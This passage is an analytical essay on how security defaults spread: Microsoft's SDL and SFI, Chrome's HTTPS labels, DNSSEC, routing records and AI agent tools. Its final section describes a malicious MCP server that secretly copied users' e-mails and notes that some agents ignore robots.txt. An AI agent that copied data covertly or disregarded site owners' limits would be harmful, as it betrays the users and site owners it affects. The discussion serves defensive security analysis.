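Former employees took the methods with them to other companies. Christopher Budd, who worked at Microsoft from 2001 to 2010, argues in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* that knowing the methods was not enough. Before the memo, his team kept a list of the excuses product groups gave for not fixing flaws, such as "nobody will ever find them". The memo ended that resistance, but his former colleagues had to win the same arguments again at companies whose leaders had given no such order. Budd wanted other chief executives to write similar memos, so he may overstate what Gates's memo achieved. Still, an engineer who knows how to build a threat model can't delay a release without management's support.

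Large customers could press software makers through their contracts. In 2007 the White House budget office told US agencies to use a standard set of secure Windows settings, and suggested contract terms requiring ordinary programs to run without administrator rights. This gave companies that wanted to sell to the government a reason to fix their programs, though they could do so without adopting the rest of the SDL.

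In the same year, Microsoft, the storage company EMC and others founded SAFECode, an industry group for sharing their methods. ISO/IEC 27034-1, a 2011 international standard for application security, uses the SDL as a worked example, and NIST's 2022 Secure Software Development Framework cites it. A customer could name these standards in a contract, but neither SAFECode nor the standards bodies could make a company follow them.

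### What EMC, Adobe and Cisco adopted

In a post for the memo's tenth anniversary, now on the website of Dell, which later bought EMC, the founder of EMC's product security programme writes that Microsoft's willingness to share its methods was key to EMC's early success. Attackers were less interested in EMC than in Microsoft, so EMC had time to see what worked. It began to introduce its own SDL in 2006, when it could buy code scanners instead of building them. It also changed threat modelling by having developers apply a fixed library of threats to each part of a diagram, so they did not have to imagine every possible attack. The post names specific practices and dates, though an anniversary post by a business partner is bound to be generous.

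Adobe already had a similar process for new code when attackers began to exploit its PDF reader heavily. In 2009 it started a project to strengthen the reader's old code and began releasing scheduled patches on the same day of the week as Microsoft. The next year, with advice from engineers at Microsoft and Google, it added a sandbox to limit the damage a malicious file can do.

Cisco, which makes network equipment, has a Secure Development Lifecycle that includes threat modelling, code scanning and testing before release. But in 2018 it had to remove built-in accounts with fixed passwords from several products. Its own testing had found some of them, but only after the products had been released.

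An intrusion in March 2011 involved products from three companies that had such a process. Attackers e-mailed a Microsoft Excel file to staff at RSA, EMC's security division. The file exploited a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player, and the attackers then stole information about SecurID, the devices that RSA's customers used to log in. EMC's SDL covered how it built products, but the stolen information was on the company's own network.

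The best-known survey of secure development practices is the Building Security In Maturity Model. It began in 2009 with nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Adobe and EMC, and sorted what they did into 110 activities. Later editions have covered more than 100 companies. Many large companies therefore do work that resembles parts of Microsoft's SDL. But companies volunteer for the survey, so it probably makes these practices look more common than they are. The survey also can't show that companies learned the practices from Microsoft, since Google and others developed their own methods.

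A company can also carry out every activity on the list without letting a bad result stop a release. Other companies could copy the description of Microsoft's final review, but their own leaders had to give somebody the power to block a release.

Microsoft has power over outside software that has to pass through Windows. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), Windows 11 now by default loads only drivers signed by Microsoft's hardware compatibility programme. Driver makers must therefore meet the programme's requirements for the finished driver, but they can write it however they like.

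### The 2023 break-in at Exchange Online

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the e-mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable. The board was a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents.

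When someone logs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service for organisations, Microsoft issues a digital pass called a token, signed with a secret key. The mail server lets in anyone whose token has a valid signature. The hackers had obtained one of the signing keys, so they could make their own tokens.

Microsoft had created that key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it stopped replacing such keys by hand that year, after a large cloud outage, and had not finished a system to replace them automatically. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open organisations' accounts as well.

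The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, which customers without that licence could not see. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers had got the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of it, but did not correct the post until March 2024. In the meantime it disclosed a separate intrusion into its corporate e-mail and source code by a group that the US government attributes to Russian intelligence.

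The Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It quoted Gates's 2002 memo and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". It suggested that Microsoft consider giving new cloud features a lower priority until security had improved substantially. It also compared Microsoft with other cloud providers such as Google, which recorded as many of its tokens as possible in a database when it issued them so that it could recognise forgeries. The board got much of this information from Microsoft's competitors, but Microsoft did not contest its main findings. Brad Smith, by then the company's president, told Congress in June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

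### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) in November 2023 and expanded it a month after the board's report. Microsoft's *Prioritizing security above all else* (2024), a memo from chief executive Satya Nadella, divides the work into six areas: protecting identities and secrets, isolating production systems, protecting networks, protecting the systems engineers use to build software, detecting threats, and responding to them faster. GeekWire reported that Nadella, like Gates, told staff to choose security when it conflicted with another priority. In August 2024 Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review.

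By April 2025 Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) for 11 months, or about 31,000 person-years, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). The 2002 development halt took about 1,400 person-years if all 8,500 people whom Microsoft trained for it spent two months on it. But the SFI figure may include security work that engineers would have done anyway. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected Microsoft's claim that SFI was the largest such effort in history, because the company had not stopped developing its main products as it did in 2002. Managers under SFI still have to weigh security against new features, which Windows managers did not have to do during the halt.

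Microsoft also tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security. Fortune (2024) reported that Nadella asked for one part of his 2024 pay to be halved, but his total pay still rose by more than $30 million. In the year to June 2025, security counted for 10% of his cash bonus, and the directors gave him 140% out of a possible 200%, according to Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025). His target bonus was three times his salary, and shares made up 83% of his target pay, so security determined a little over 1% of that target pay. Xbox revenue growth counted for 15% of the share award, about ten times the weight of security. Nadella's pay fell by about 6% the following year, and Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, reports that weak Xbox revenue reduced his bonus. Such small incentives can show staff what the directors value, but they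 are unlikely to change a chief executive's decisions.

Some of the pressure on employees has since eased. In November 2025 Microsoft stopped asking employees in their reviews what they had done for security, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*. They must still set at least one security goal, and People Matters describes security as the only priority that remains compulsory. In February 2026 Charlie Bell, who had led SFI, moved to engineering quality, and Hayete Gallot took over security. Nadella wrote in *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026) that he and Bell had planned the change for some time.

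Progress has been uneven. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists 28 objectives, of which five were close to completion and 12 showed significant progress. In July 2026 Microsoft reported that three had reached their target, three were nearly complete and 12 showed significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, the number with at least significant progress rose by only one in eight months, from 17 to 18.

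Several of the figures concern weaknesses that attackers had used. The Russian group got into Microsoft through a test account protected only by a password, then used an old test application to reach corporate e-mail. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), 99.97% of its user and device combinations now have a second login check that resists phishing, and it has removed 1.4 million unused applications. By September 2024, Microsoft had also begun to store its token-signing keys in protected hardware and replace them automatically.

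These changes would make both intrusions harder to repeat. But the figures come from Microsoft, and they count protections, not successful attacks. The US government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, before they could check the changes.

### Did the priority fade, or did the problems change?

Microsoft may have given security less attention once the worms had stopped and Gates had left. In September 2014, seven months after Nadella became chief executive, the company broke up its separate Trustworthy Computing group and moved the work into other divisions. Its decision, after an outage, to stop replacing keys also suggests that it put keeping the service running ahead of security. But Gates had not fully settled that conflict in his memo, because he asked for dependable services as well as secure ones.

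The move to cloud services is another possible explanation. Microsoft used to write software that its customers ran themselves. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, points out in Microsoft's anniversary account that the company now has to run its services securely too. A review before release can't ensure that somebody will replace a key five years later. Mistakes in the cloud can also affect many more people at once. A thief who stole a key from one company's mail server in 2002 could read that company's mail, whereas the key stolen from Microsoft could open almost any Exchange Online account in the world.

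The cloud explains the scale of the damage better than it explains why Microsoft was vulnerable. Microsoft's competitors also ran cloud services, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that they had redesigned their login systems after attacks in 2009 on Google and more than two dozen other companies. Security firms link those attacks, and the 2011 attack on RSA, to the group that later broke into Exchange Online, so Microsoft had plenty of warning. Part of the failure was also a case of spoofing, the first category in Microsoft's own threat-modelling method, because a server accepted a consumer key for a government mailbox.

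Microsoft's traditional products also had serious flaws in this period. In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through self-hosted SharePoint servers after Microsoft's first patch failed to fix the vulnerability completely.

Nobody has published a consistent measure of how highly Microsoft prioritized security between 2004 and 2023, so it is hard to say when a decline began. The evidence fits both explanations combined. Microsoft kept its process for checking products and extended it to the cloud, but its leaders put off an expensive redesign of old login systems until an intrusion embarrassed them. In 2001 they had also acted only after customers began to consider leaving.

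### Government rules on secure defaults

The European Union is making some of these practices compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network and requires products to be secure by default and by design, according to the law firm Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Most of its requirements apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Companies that break the main requirements risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Microsoft never had a comparable penalty for outside developers who ignored the SDL.

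The duty to report security problems began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix's release, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies mostly disclosed flaws voluntarily before then.

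The Act will improve defaults slowly. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later, although the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the reporting duty covers them too. People may therefore use products with unsafe defaults for years, as they did when they reinstalled Windows XP from old discs. The Act covers a cloud service only if a product needs it to perform one of its functions, and other cloud services come under a separate EU law.

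The United States has relied more on persuasion and on the government's power as a customer. In 2023 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, began urging software makers to ship products with secure defaults, and in 2024 it introduced a voluntary pledge, which more than 250 companies had signed by early 2025. A stricter rule, which grew out of a 2021 executive order, required federal agencies from 2024 to get software makers to attest that they followed secure development practices based on NIST's framework. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that requirement and left each agency to decide what assurance it needed. American companies that sell software in Europe will have to meet the EU's rules on defaults from December 2027, but they face no similar general federal law at home.

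## The market power and timing these changes needed

Google and Microsoft could pressure other companies to follow their security rules because many people used Chrome and Windows and it was hard for them to switch, even though neither company could fine anyone for ignoring those rules.

### How large Chrome and Windows were

StatCounter and W3Counter estimate each browser's share from page views on large samples of websites. The StatCounter figures below cover only desktop computers, while W3Counter's include phones.

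| Date | What Google did | Chrome's share, StatCounter | Chrome's share, W3Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Had proposed the labels a month earlier | 51.7% | 43.2% |
| January 2017 | Labelled password and card pages | 62.1% | 58.4% |
| October 2017 | Labelled pages where users typed | 63.6% | 58.8% |
| July 2018 | Labelled all HTTP pages | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Net Applications, which counted visitors instead of page views, gave Chrome a lower share than StatCounter's 62% for July 2016. CIO's *Browser Election 2016* (2016) reports that Chrome had 51% of desktop users that month by Net Applications' count, up from less than 30% a year earlier, and that Internet Explorer had held a majority until December 2015. Chrome may therefore not have been the leading browser when Google published its plan, but it had more than half of desktop use by either measure when the first labels appeared.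 By June 2018 its nearest desktop rival, Firefox, had only 11%, according to Softpedia's *Market share data points out Chrome has no rival on PCs* (2018).

Microsoft's share of personal computers was much larger. Bekker (2003), in *IDC*, reports that Windows made up 93.2% of PC operating systems shipped in 2001 and 93.8% in 2002. In March 2004, Out-Law News put Microsoft's share of the world's personal computers at more than 95%. Its share of server operating system shipments was smaller, at 50.5% in 2001 and 55.1% in 2002. Even those figures probably overstate its share of servers, because they count only paid shipments and anyone could download Linux for free.

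### When a site owner gives in

A simple model shows how market share and the cost of HTTPS work together. Let s be the warning browser's share of visits to a site, d the fraction of those visits that the site loses because of the warning, V the yearly value of all its visits, and c the yearly cost of complying. The owner complies when

s × d × V > c.

*Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) uses a more elaborate version of this idea to simulate when internet providers would adopt secure routing.

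Suppose a guest house earns $10,000 a year from bookings through its website, and a "Not secure" label puts off 2% of the visitors who see it. HTTPS costs the owner $300 a year with a paid certificate renewed by hand, or $60, mostly for occasional help, with a free one that renews automatically. The table compares a browser that accounts for 20% of visits, about Firefox's desktop share in 2014, to one that accounts for 65%, close to Chrome's in 2018.

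| Cost of HTTPS | Browser with 20% of visits (loss of $40) | Browser with 65% of visits (loss of $130) |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | Stays on HTTP | Stays on HTTP |
| $60 | Stays on HTTP | Switches to HTTPS |

Neither the free certificate nor the larger browser is enough alone. Rearranging the condition to V > c / (s × d) shows which other sites would switch. With the expensive certificate and the small browser, only sites worth more than $75,000 a year would switch. The free certificate alone lowers that threshold to $15,000, and the larger browser alone lowers it to about $23,000. Together they lower it to about $4,600, because the two effects multiply. Small sites far outnumber large ones, so the combination could move many more sites than the two changes would if they happened separately.

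These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of d for Chrome's label. But d depends on the strength of the warning. If a full-page warning turned away 90% of visitors, the guest house would lose $1,800 a year from a browser with 20% of visits, enough to justify even the paid certificate. A vendor that can block pages therefore needs much less market share than one that can only label them. That is why Apple could limit certificate lifetimes on its own in 2020, when Safari had less than a fifth of page views by W3Counter's count.

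The model works badly for a site that earns nothing, such as a choir's, because no label will persuade the owner to pay for anything if V is close to zero. But a hosting company can add up the value of thousands of customers' sites and set up HTTPS for all of them at once, at a very low cost per site. If Google announces a stronger warning for next year, owners and hosts may also act on the loss they expect rather than the loss they have now.

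### What a warning costs the browser maker

A warning also has a cost for the company that shows it. Let u be the share of page loads that are still insecure and k the harm to the user each time a warning appears, whether in annoyance, lost time or pages the user gives up on. The total breakage is

B = u × k.

Suppose users start to leave the browser when B goes above some limit L. The strongest warning the vendor can use without driving users away is then k = L / u, so the vendor can use a harsher warning when fewer pages are insecure.

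In Firefox, HTTP's share of page loads fell from about 68% in December 2014 to about 25% in July 2018. In Chrome, it was about 2% when Google planned its permission prompt. With the same limit L, Google could show a warning 2.7 times as harsh in 2018 as in 2014, and 34 times as harsh by the time of the prompt. In 2014, a full-page warning for every HTTP page would have interrupted someone who opened 100 pages a day about 68 times a day.

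The two models affect each other. A mild label pushes the sites that lose most from it to adopt HTTPS, which lowers u. The vendor can then risk a stronger warning, which raises d and pushes sites with less at stake to switch too. If Google had started with a full-page warning, d would have been high immediately, but users could have left Chrome, reducing its market share. Starting gently protected s until free certificates and the other pressures on site owners had lowered u.

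Parisa Tabriz, a Google engineering director, gave a similar account at the Black Hat security conference in August 2018. Sheridan (2018), in *Google Engineering Lead on Lessons Learned From Chrome's HTTPS Push*, quotes her as saying that the change "had to be gradual" and very intentional. But the work took years longer than the team had expected, and Tabriz said management could have cancelled it. Support from outside security specialists helped convince Chrome's leaders at the start, and regular progress reports kept the project going.

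### Why Microsoft could wait, and why it stopped waiting

A Chrome user can install another browser in a few minutes, so Google's limit L was probably low. Microsoft's was much higher. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007) explains that people found it hard to leave Windows because users wanted the operating system with the most programs, and software makers wrote programs for the system with the most users. A company whose backup program failed under Windows XP Service Pack 2 could complain, postpone the update or turn off the firewall, but to leave Windows it would have had to replace most of its other programs too.

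This fits Anderson and Moore's argument that a company becomes stricter with outside developers after it has won its market. If Microsoft had broken dozens of popular programs while it was still competing for developers, some developers might have moved to a rival system, and users might have followed.

Microsoft's dominance allowed it to make these changes, but it can't have been the reason for them, because the European Commission found that the company's market share had been very high since at least 1996, six years before Gates's memo. The more immediate pressure came from the server market, where Linux had 23% of paid shipments in 2002 and Gartner was telling clients to stop using Microsoft's web server.

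Even there, customers had limited power. The Commission found that buyers of office servers valued security and reliability, but that these came second because Microsoft's servers worked so much better with Windows PCs than rival servers did. Microsoft's overall server share also rose in the year after the worms. Customers may have found leaving too difficult, or Microsoft's promises may have reassured them. So Microsoft seems to have reacted more to the risk of losing customers than to actual losses. It then had enough power over desktop software to make other companies adapt.

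### The risk that users choose another browser

The first browser maker to warn users about insecure sites risks losing them to competitors. In *Re* (2014), a reply to Google's proposal, a participant imagined a user thinking "Chrome tells me this site is insecure, but Firefox is fine" and switching to Firefox. He called this a collective action problem. Even if every browser maker wanted a more secure web, each would have a reason to let another annoy its users first.

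He wanted the browser makers to agree on thresholds for each stage and on how to measure them, whereas Google's proposal had left the pace to each company. He also suggested that Firefox begin with a neutral symbol, a black eye that would open a message about possible interception.

The browser makers moved in the same direction without adopting a common timetable. Firefox and Chrome both began warning about HTTP pages with password fields in January 2017. Safari began warning about password and card forms in March 2018. Chrome started labelling all HTTP pages in July 2018, followed by Safari in March 2019 and Firefox in October 2019. Edge did the same in January 2020, when Microsoft rebuilt it on Chromium.

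For at least eight months, anyone who disliked Chrome's general label could have switched to a browser without one. Yet Chrome's share of desktop page views rose from 67.6% in July 2018 to 68.9% in October 2019, while Firefox's fell from 11.2% to 9.3%. People choose browsers for many reasons, so these figures don't rule out that some users left because of the label, but they suggest that few did. The label let every page load, so this episode provides little evidence of what users do when a security check stops a site from loading.

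### DNSSEC, where users blamed the company that checked

DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the DNS, provides better evidence on that. A domain's owner signs its records, and a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can check the signatures. Most people use a resolver run by their internet provider. If the resolver checks a signature and finds it wrong, it returns an error and the site doesn't load.

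Comcast began checking signatures for its customers in 2012. On 18 January that year, NASA made a signing error that blocked its own websites for anyone whose resolver checked. Internet Society (2012) reports that some people thought Comcast was blocking NASA on purpose and advised others to use a resolver that didn't check. The timing made the suspicion worse, because websites were protesting that day against two proposed American copyright laws (Internet Society, 2015).

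Unlike an ordinary DNS mistake, which affects everybody, a signing mistake affects only people whose resolver checks signatures, as Livingood points out, so that resolver looks broken while competitors that don't check look fine. Ebersman, Kumari and colleagues warned in *Definition and Use of DNSSEC Negative Trust Anchors* (2015) that complaints could lead operators to stop checking or never start. Petr Špaček, an engineer at the resolver developer ISC, likewise wrote in *Quad9 DNSSEC Validation?* (2021) that people routinely switch to whichever resolver "works", even if it works only because it doesn't check.

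Comcast benefited when Google's public resolver, a popular alternative to its own, began full checking in May 2013. When HBO made a similar mistake with its new streaming site in 2015, people told the Internet Society that they couldn't reach the site through Google either. By 2018 Comcast could tell customers who wanted to switch that Google checked too, although Crowe (2018) still complained in *Negative Trust Anchors* that "we get the blame" when checks fail.

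Operators also developed a temporary exception called a negative trust anchor, which lets a resolver stop checking one faulty domain while it continues to check the rest. Ebersman and colleagues recommend that trained staff decide whether to make an exception for each domain, after ruling out an attack, and that it last no more than a week.

Cloudflare, which also runs a public resolver, used such exceptions for entire country domains in 2026. *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026) describes how the operator of Germany's .de domain began publishing incorrect signatures on 5 May. In July the operator of Albania's .al domain made a mistake while changing its keys, and government, bank and media sites became unreachable. Cloudflare could not reach the operator, whose contact addresses were also under .al. About three hours after the failure began, Cloudflare stopped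 checking signatures for all of .al. The operator then removed the link that let resolvers verify .al, so enforcement ended up leaving the domain less secure than before. Cloudflare (2026) reported that .al was still unprotected at the time of publication.

APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that after 20 years, resolver checking had reached 36% and only 7% of domains had a complete chain of signatures in 2025. The 36% figure means s is not negligible in the site owner's model, but d is zero because resolvers still accept unsigned domains. An owner who ignores DNSSEC therefore loses no visitors (s × d × V is zero), while one who signs the domain and makes a mistake may lose a large share of them. Browsers treated HTTPS in much the same way until they began to label HTTP pages.

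A resolver operator can't solve this by rejecting unsigned domains, because that would block 93% of domains. Making signing cheaper and easier is more realistic. About 60% of the Netherlands' .nl domains had DNSSEC by early 2023, apparently because of incentives, including financial ones, according to APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023). Several countries' domains now update their signing records automatically, but .com, which has 42% of all domains, can't do this without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system.

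The Dutch experience also supports the vendor's model. Internet providers there were reluctant to check signatures while many .nl domains had configuration errors. SIDN's *Problematic domain names* explains that the registry worked to reduce the errors until they affected about 0.1% of signed domains, and breakage was then no longer an obstacle to checking.

### Internet routing, where no company is large enough

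The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. They use a protocol called BGP to announce which addresses they can reach, and BGP has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan but took it offline for most of the internet.

In the main defence against address hijacking, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the network allowed to announce it, and other networks reject announcements that contradict the record. No single network carries enough of the world's traffic to force the rest to publish records. Announcements with no record still get through, so an operator that doesn't publish one suffers no harm until somebody hijacks its addresses.

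The ISP Column (2019), a newsletter on internet technology, lists reasons why such changes fail. Some need nearly everyone to take part. Others bring a common benefit but give early adopters no clear advantage. Network operators also have other priorities. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013) cites a survey of 100 operators in which the most popular policy was to prefer a secure route only when no shorter or cheaper insecure one was available. The least popular policy was to always prefer the secure route.

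Low technical effort has not been enough either. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) found that with very little technical work, organisations could protect nearly half of the uncovered address blocks in IPv4, the older and more common type of internet address, and over 70% of those in the newer IPv6. They attribute the gap to a lack of guidance on how to plan the records, which suggests that c includes the effort of working out what to do.

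Routing security has still improved a great deal without a dominant company. The share of address space covered by records is 2.5 to 3 times what it was in 2019, according to Gouda and colleagues. On 1 May 2024, records covered a majority of IPv4 routes for the first time (Madory and Snijders, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, 2024). By February 2026, 60.3% of routes matched a record (APNIC, *Routing security in APAC*, 2026). Gorman (*Routing Security Update*, 2026) credits continued outreach and requirements set by service providers.

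Several large networks now reject false announcements, and each protects its customers even if those customers do nothing. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that announcements contradicting a record rarely spread to more than a third of the internet. This gives address holders a reason to publish records, because other networks will use them immediately.

China moved much faster. Kentik found that records covered 4% of its routes in April 2026 and 81% by July, after the national address registry published them for the country's main internet providers. In South Korea, coverage was still nearly zero. A registry that can act for many networks has the same advantage as a web host that turns on HTTPS for all its customers. It can also cause damage on the same scale, although the best example is a small one. An error in a record for North Korea's four address blocks took the country's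 internet offline.

Partial adoption leaves large gaps. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) cites an estimate that even if 60% of networks rejected false announcements, an attacker who announced part of somebody's address block would still succeed 40% of the time. A network that rejects them may still pass its traffic to one that doesn't, and not notice the diversion. The records confirm who may announce an address, but not the path that traffic takes. Records for checking the path exist for about 0.5% of networks, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

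### The four cases side by side

| Condition | Chrome's HTTP labels, 2017–2018 | Windows XP Service Pack 2, 2004 | DNSSEC | Routing records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 62–68% of desktop page views | About 94% of new PCs in 2002 | Resolver checking at 36% in 2025 | No single network has a large share |
| Control of a point others must pass | The browser | The operating system | The resolver | Each network controls only its own part |
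| Cost of complying | Low after Let's Encrypt | Low for many programs, higher for background services | High where owners sign by hand | Low for many networks |
| Loss from not complying | Some visitors | A program that stops working | None | None until a hijack |
| Users' ability to leave | Easy | Hard | Easy | Moderate, by changing provider |
| Support from rivals | Firefox early, all the main browsers by 2020 | Not needed | Google from 2013, but operators make exceptions | Several major networks |
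| Triggering crisis | Snowden disclosures, 2013 | Blaster worm, 2003 | Discovery of an easy way to forge DNS answers, 2008 | YouTube outage, 2008 |
| Adoption when pressure began | 52% of Firefox page loads | Browsers and e-mail already worked | Very few signed domains | At most 40% of address space in 2019 |

Every case had a crisis, so a crisis can't explain why some changes happened faster than others. A crisis may still have been necessary, since Microsoft dominated the desktop for years without acting. Controlling a step that users must go through isn't enough either, because DNS resolvers have that control and can make a site unreachable, yet they haven't forced a similar change.

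The clearest difference is that Chrome and Windows penalized those who did nothing, while resolvers and networks still accept them. Google and Microsoft could do this because enough websites and programs already worked under the new rules, a stage DNSSEC never reached. However, four cases are too few to rank the conditions, and HTTPS also had help that DNSSEC lacked, from hosts and publishers of web features.

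### Whether several companies can replace a dominant one

In the site owner's model, s can be the combined share of several browsers that show the same warning. In July 2012 StatCounter put Chrome at 34% of desktop page views, Internet Explorer at 32% and Firefox at 24%. Any two of them together had more than half, so by agreeing to show the same warning they could have had the market power that Chrome later had alone. Users would also have had fewer other browsers to switch to. By July 2018 such an agreement would have needed Google, because all of Chrome's desktop rivals combined had less than a third of page views.

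Market dominance is therefore not strictly necessary. Visa and Mastercard had made online merchants use HTTPS although neither had the whole market, and large networks now work together to limit false routes. When Black Hat founder Jeff Moss introduced Tabriz, he said "maybe 20 companies" were in a position to raise security for everyone. But agreement takes time, and any company whose support the others need can delay it. Google, by contrast, could label HTTP pages as soon as its own managers approved.

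The two approaches also carry different risks under competition law. In the European Union a company may dominate a market, but it then has what the competition commissioner Mario Monti called a "special responsibility" not to obstruct competition. In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for withholding information that rival servers needed to work well with Windows, and for tying its own media player to Windows.

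The media player ruling matters for secure defaults because Microsoft had argued that a ready-made set of defaults saved customers time and confusion. The Commission answered that PC makers could choose a media player for their customers. It also said that it was irrelevant that customers didn't have to use Microsoft's player, and that it did not need to prove that competition had already disappeared.

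Five months later, Service Pack 2 turned on a firewall by default, although other companies sold firewalls. Microsoft had a better justification this time, since an infected computer attacks other people's computers and a PC maker has little reason to prevent that. The Commission brought no case over the firewall. But Microsoft could not assume that a security purpose would protect every default it chose, and Symantec soon tested the limits of that protection by complaining about the Vista kernel.

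Companies that act together face a different rule. Both EU and American law restrict agreements between competitors, even when none of them is dominant. If the main browser makers agreed in private to reject one certificate authority, that authority could accuse them of a boycott. Agreeing on a technical standard is usually safer if any interested company can help write it, the process is public and nobody has to adopt the result. For years, the CA/Browser Forum opened its meetings with a reminder about antitrust law.

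The browser makers' approach to HTTP pages avoided much of this risk. Google published its plan, invited comments and moved first, and the others decided separately whether and when to follow. Competition law generally allows companies to reach similar decisions independently. But Google had to act without knowing whether the others would follow, and a company with a smaller market share might not have dared to do that.

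## Who controls the defaults in AI agent tools

No maker of AI agent tools has a product as hard to avoid as Windows was in 2004, so the argument that one of them can still set security norms for the others depends mostly on timing.

### The argument for building early

The strongest form of the argument is that a developer that cares about safety should build good agent tools early and get them widely used, because whatever the early tools allow by default will probably last. Companies are now choosing the tools their AI agents will run on, and outside developers are writing programs to fit the most popular ones. The more programs depend on a tool, the harder it is to change how the tool works. On this view, if the developer waits, competitors will choose the defaults, and it will later have to persuade everyone to change them.

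In August 2025, Anthropic published *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, hoping the framework would "help establish emerging standards". Its *Trustworthy agents*, published in April 2026, explained how the company applies the framework's principles in its products and what industry, standards bodies and governments could build together.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest a certification system that would warn people and other agents not to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards, just as browsers flag sites without HTTPS. They also argue for moving quickly, because once everyone uses an insecure system, a company that leaves it loses traffic immediately and gains little until many others leave too.

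*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with HTTPS. It credits the spread of HTTPS to free automated certificates, browser warnings and the US rule requiring HTTPS on federal websites, and proposes a counterpart for each. A free automated service could scan and certify MCP servers (the programs that offer tools to agents). The official software kits could warn users about uncertified servers by default. Large companies and government agencies could require certification for critical servers.

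The same researchers give reasons for doubt. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers don't have to use MCP, and those who do can depart from its specification. Chan and colleagues warn that a leading agent developer could make its tools incompatible with its rivals' tools, so a company may want to build early for reasons unrelated to safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agent providers may not agree on common standards or follow them. Some popular agents already ignore robots.txt, the file where a website's owner lists pages that automated programs should not visit.

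### One e-mail sent by an agent

Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an agent to e-mail an order confirmation to a customer. The shop sends its mail through Postmark, an e-mail delivery service.

1. The language model reads the owner's message and a list of available tools, then writes a request to use the e-mail tool. It could decline if something looked wrong, but training only makes that likely.
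2. The agent client, the program that runs the agent, receives the request. It can carry it out, ask the owner first, or refuse. It also controls whether the agent can connect to this MCP server at all.
3. If the server is on the internet, the client sends it an HTTP request. Since July 2026 the specification has required a header that names the tool, so a company's network gateway can block certain tools without reading the whole message. If the server is a program on the owner's computer, the client starts it, and the operating system could refuse to run it.
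4. The MCP server checks that the client has permission and contacts Postmark. It can also refuse, or send back a question for the owner to answer first.
5. Postmark checks the shop's account key and delivers the e-mail. It can reject a bad key, but it may have no idea that an agent was involved.

Bucknall and colleagues describe a real attack on this chain. The developer of an unofficial Postmark server built up trust over 15 versions, then added code that secretly copied every e-mail to an outside address. Postmark would have received valid requests, and a gateway would have received the name of an allowed tool. The client was best placed to block the new version, but only if the client's maker, or someone the maker trusted, had inspected that version.

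The client's position is the closest to a browser's, because every tool call passes through it. But the browser's task is easier, because a few calculations can show whether a certificate belongs to a domain, and no calculation can show that a program isn't malicious. A certificate doesn't prove that a website isn't malicious either. An equivalent check for agent tools could have shown the shop's owner that the server didn't come from Postmark, but it couldn't have caught a dishonest employee at Postmark.

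### Why writing the protocol is not enough

MCP's specification requires users to consent explicitly to what an agent does with their data. A client that ignores this requirement can still connect to servers, and the servers cannot verify whether the user consented. The client's developer therefore decides whether the requirement has any effect.

Netscape developed the encryption behind HTTPS in the mid-1990s, and for a while it controlled both the protocol and the most popular browser. The HTTPS standard followed in 2000, but most of the web stayed on HTTP until the 2010s.

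Netscape's browser also had to load HTTP pages because nearly all websites offered only those, and HTTP remained the default. Building early may well let a developer establish the defaults, but the developer can just as easily establish an insecure one by making protection optional. MCP added authorisation, which controls who may use an MCP server, as an optional feature in March 2025, four months after the protocol's release.

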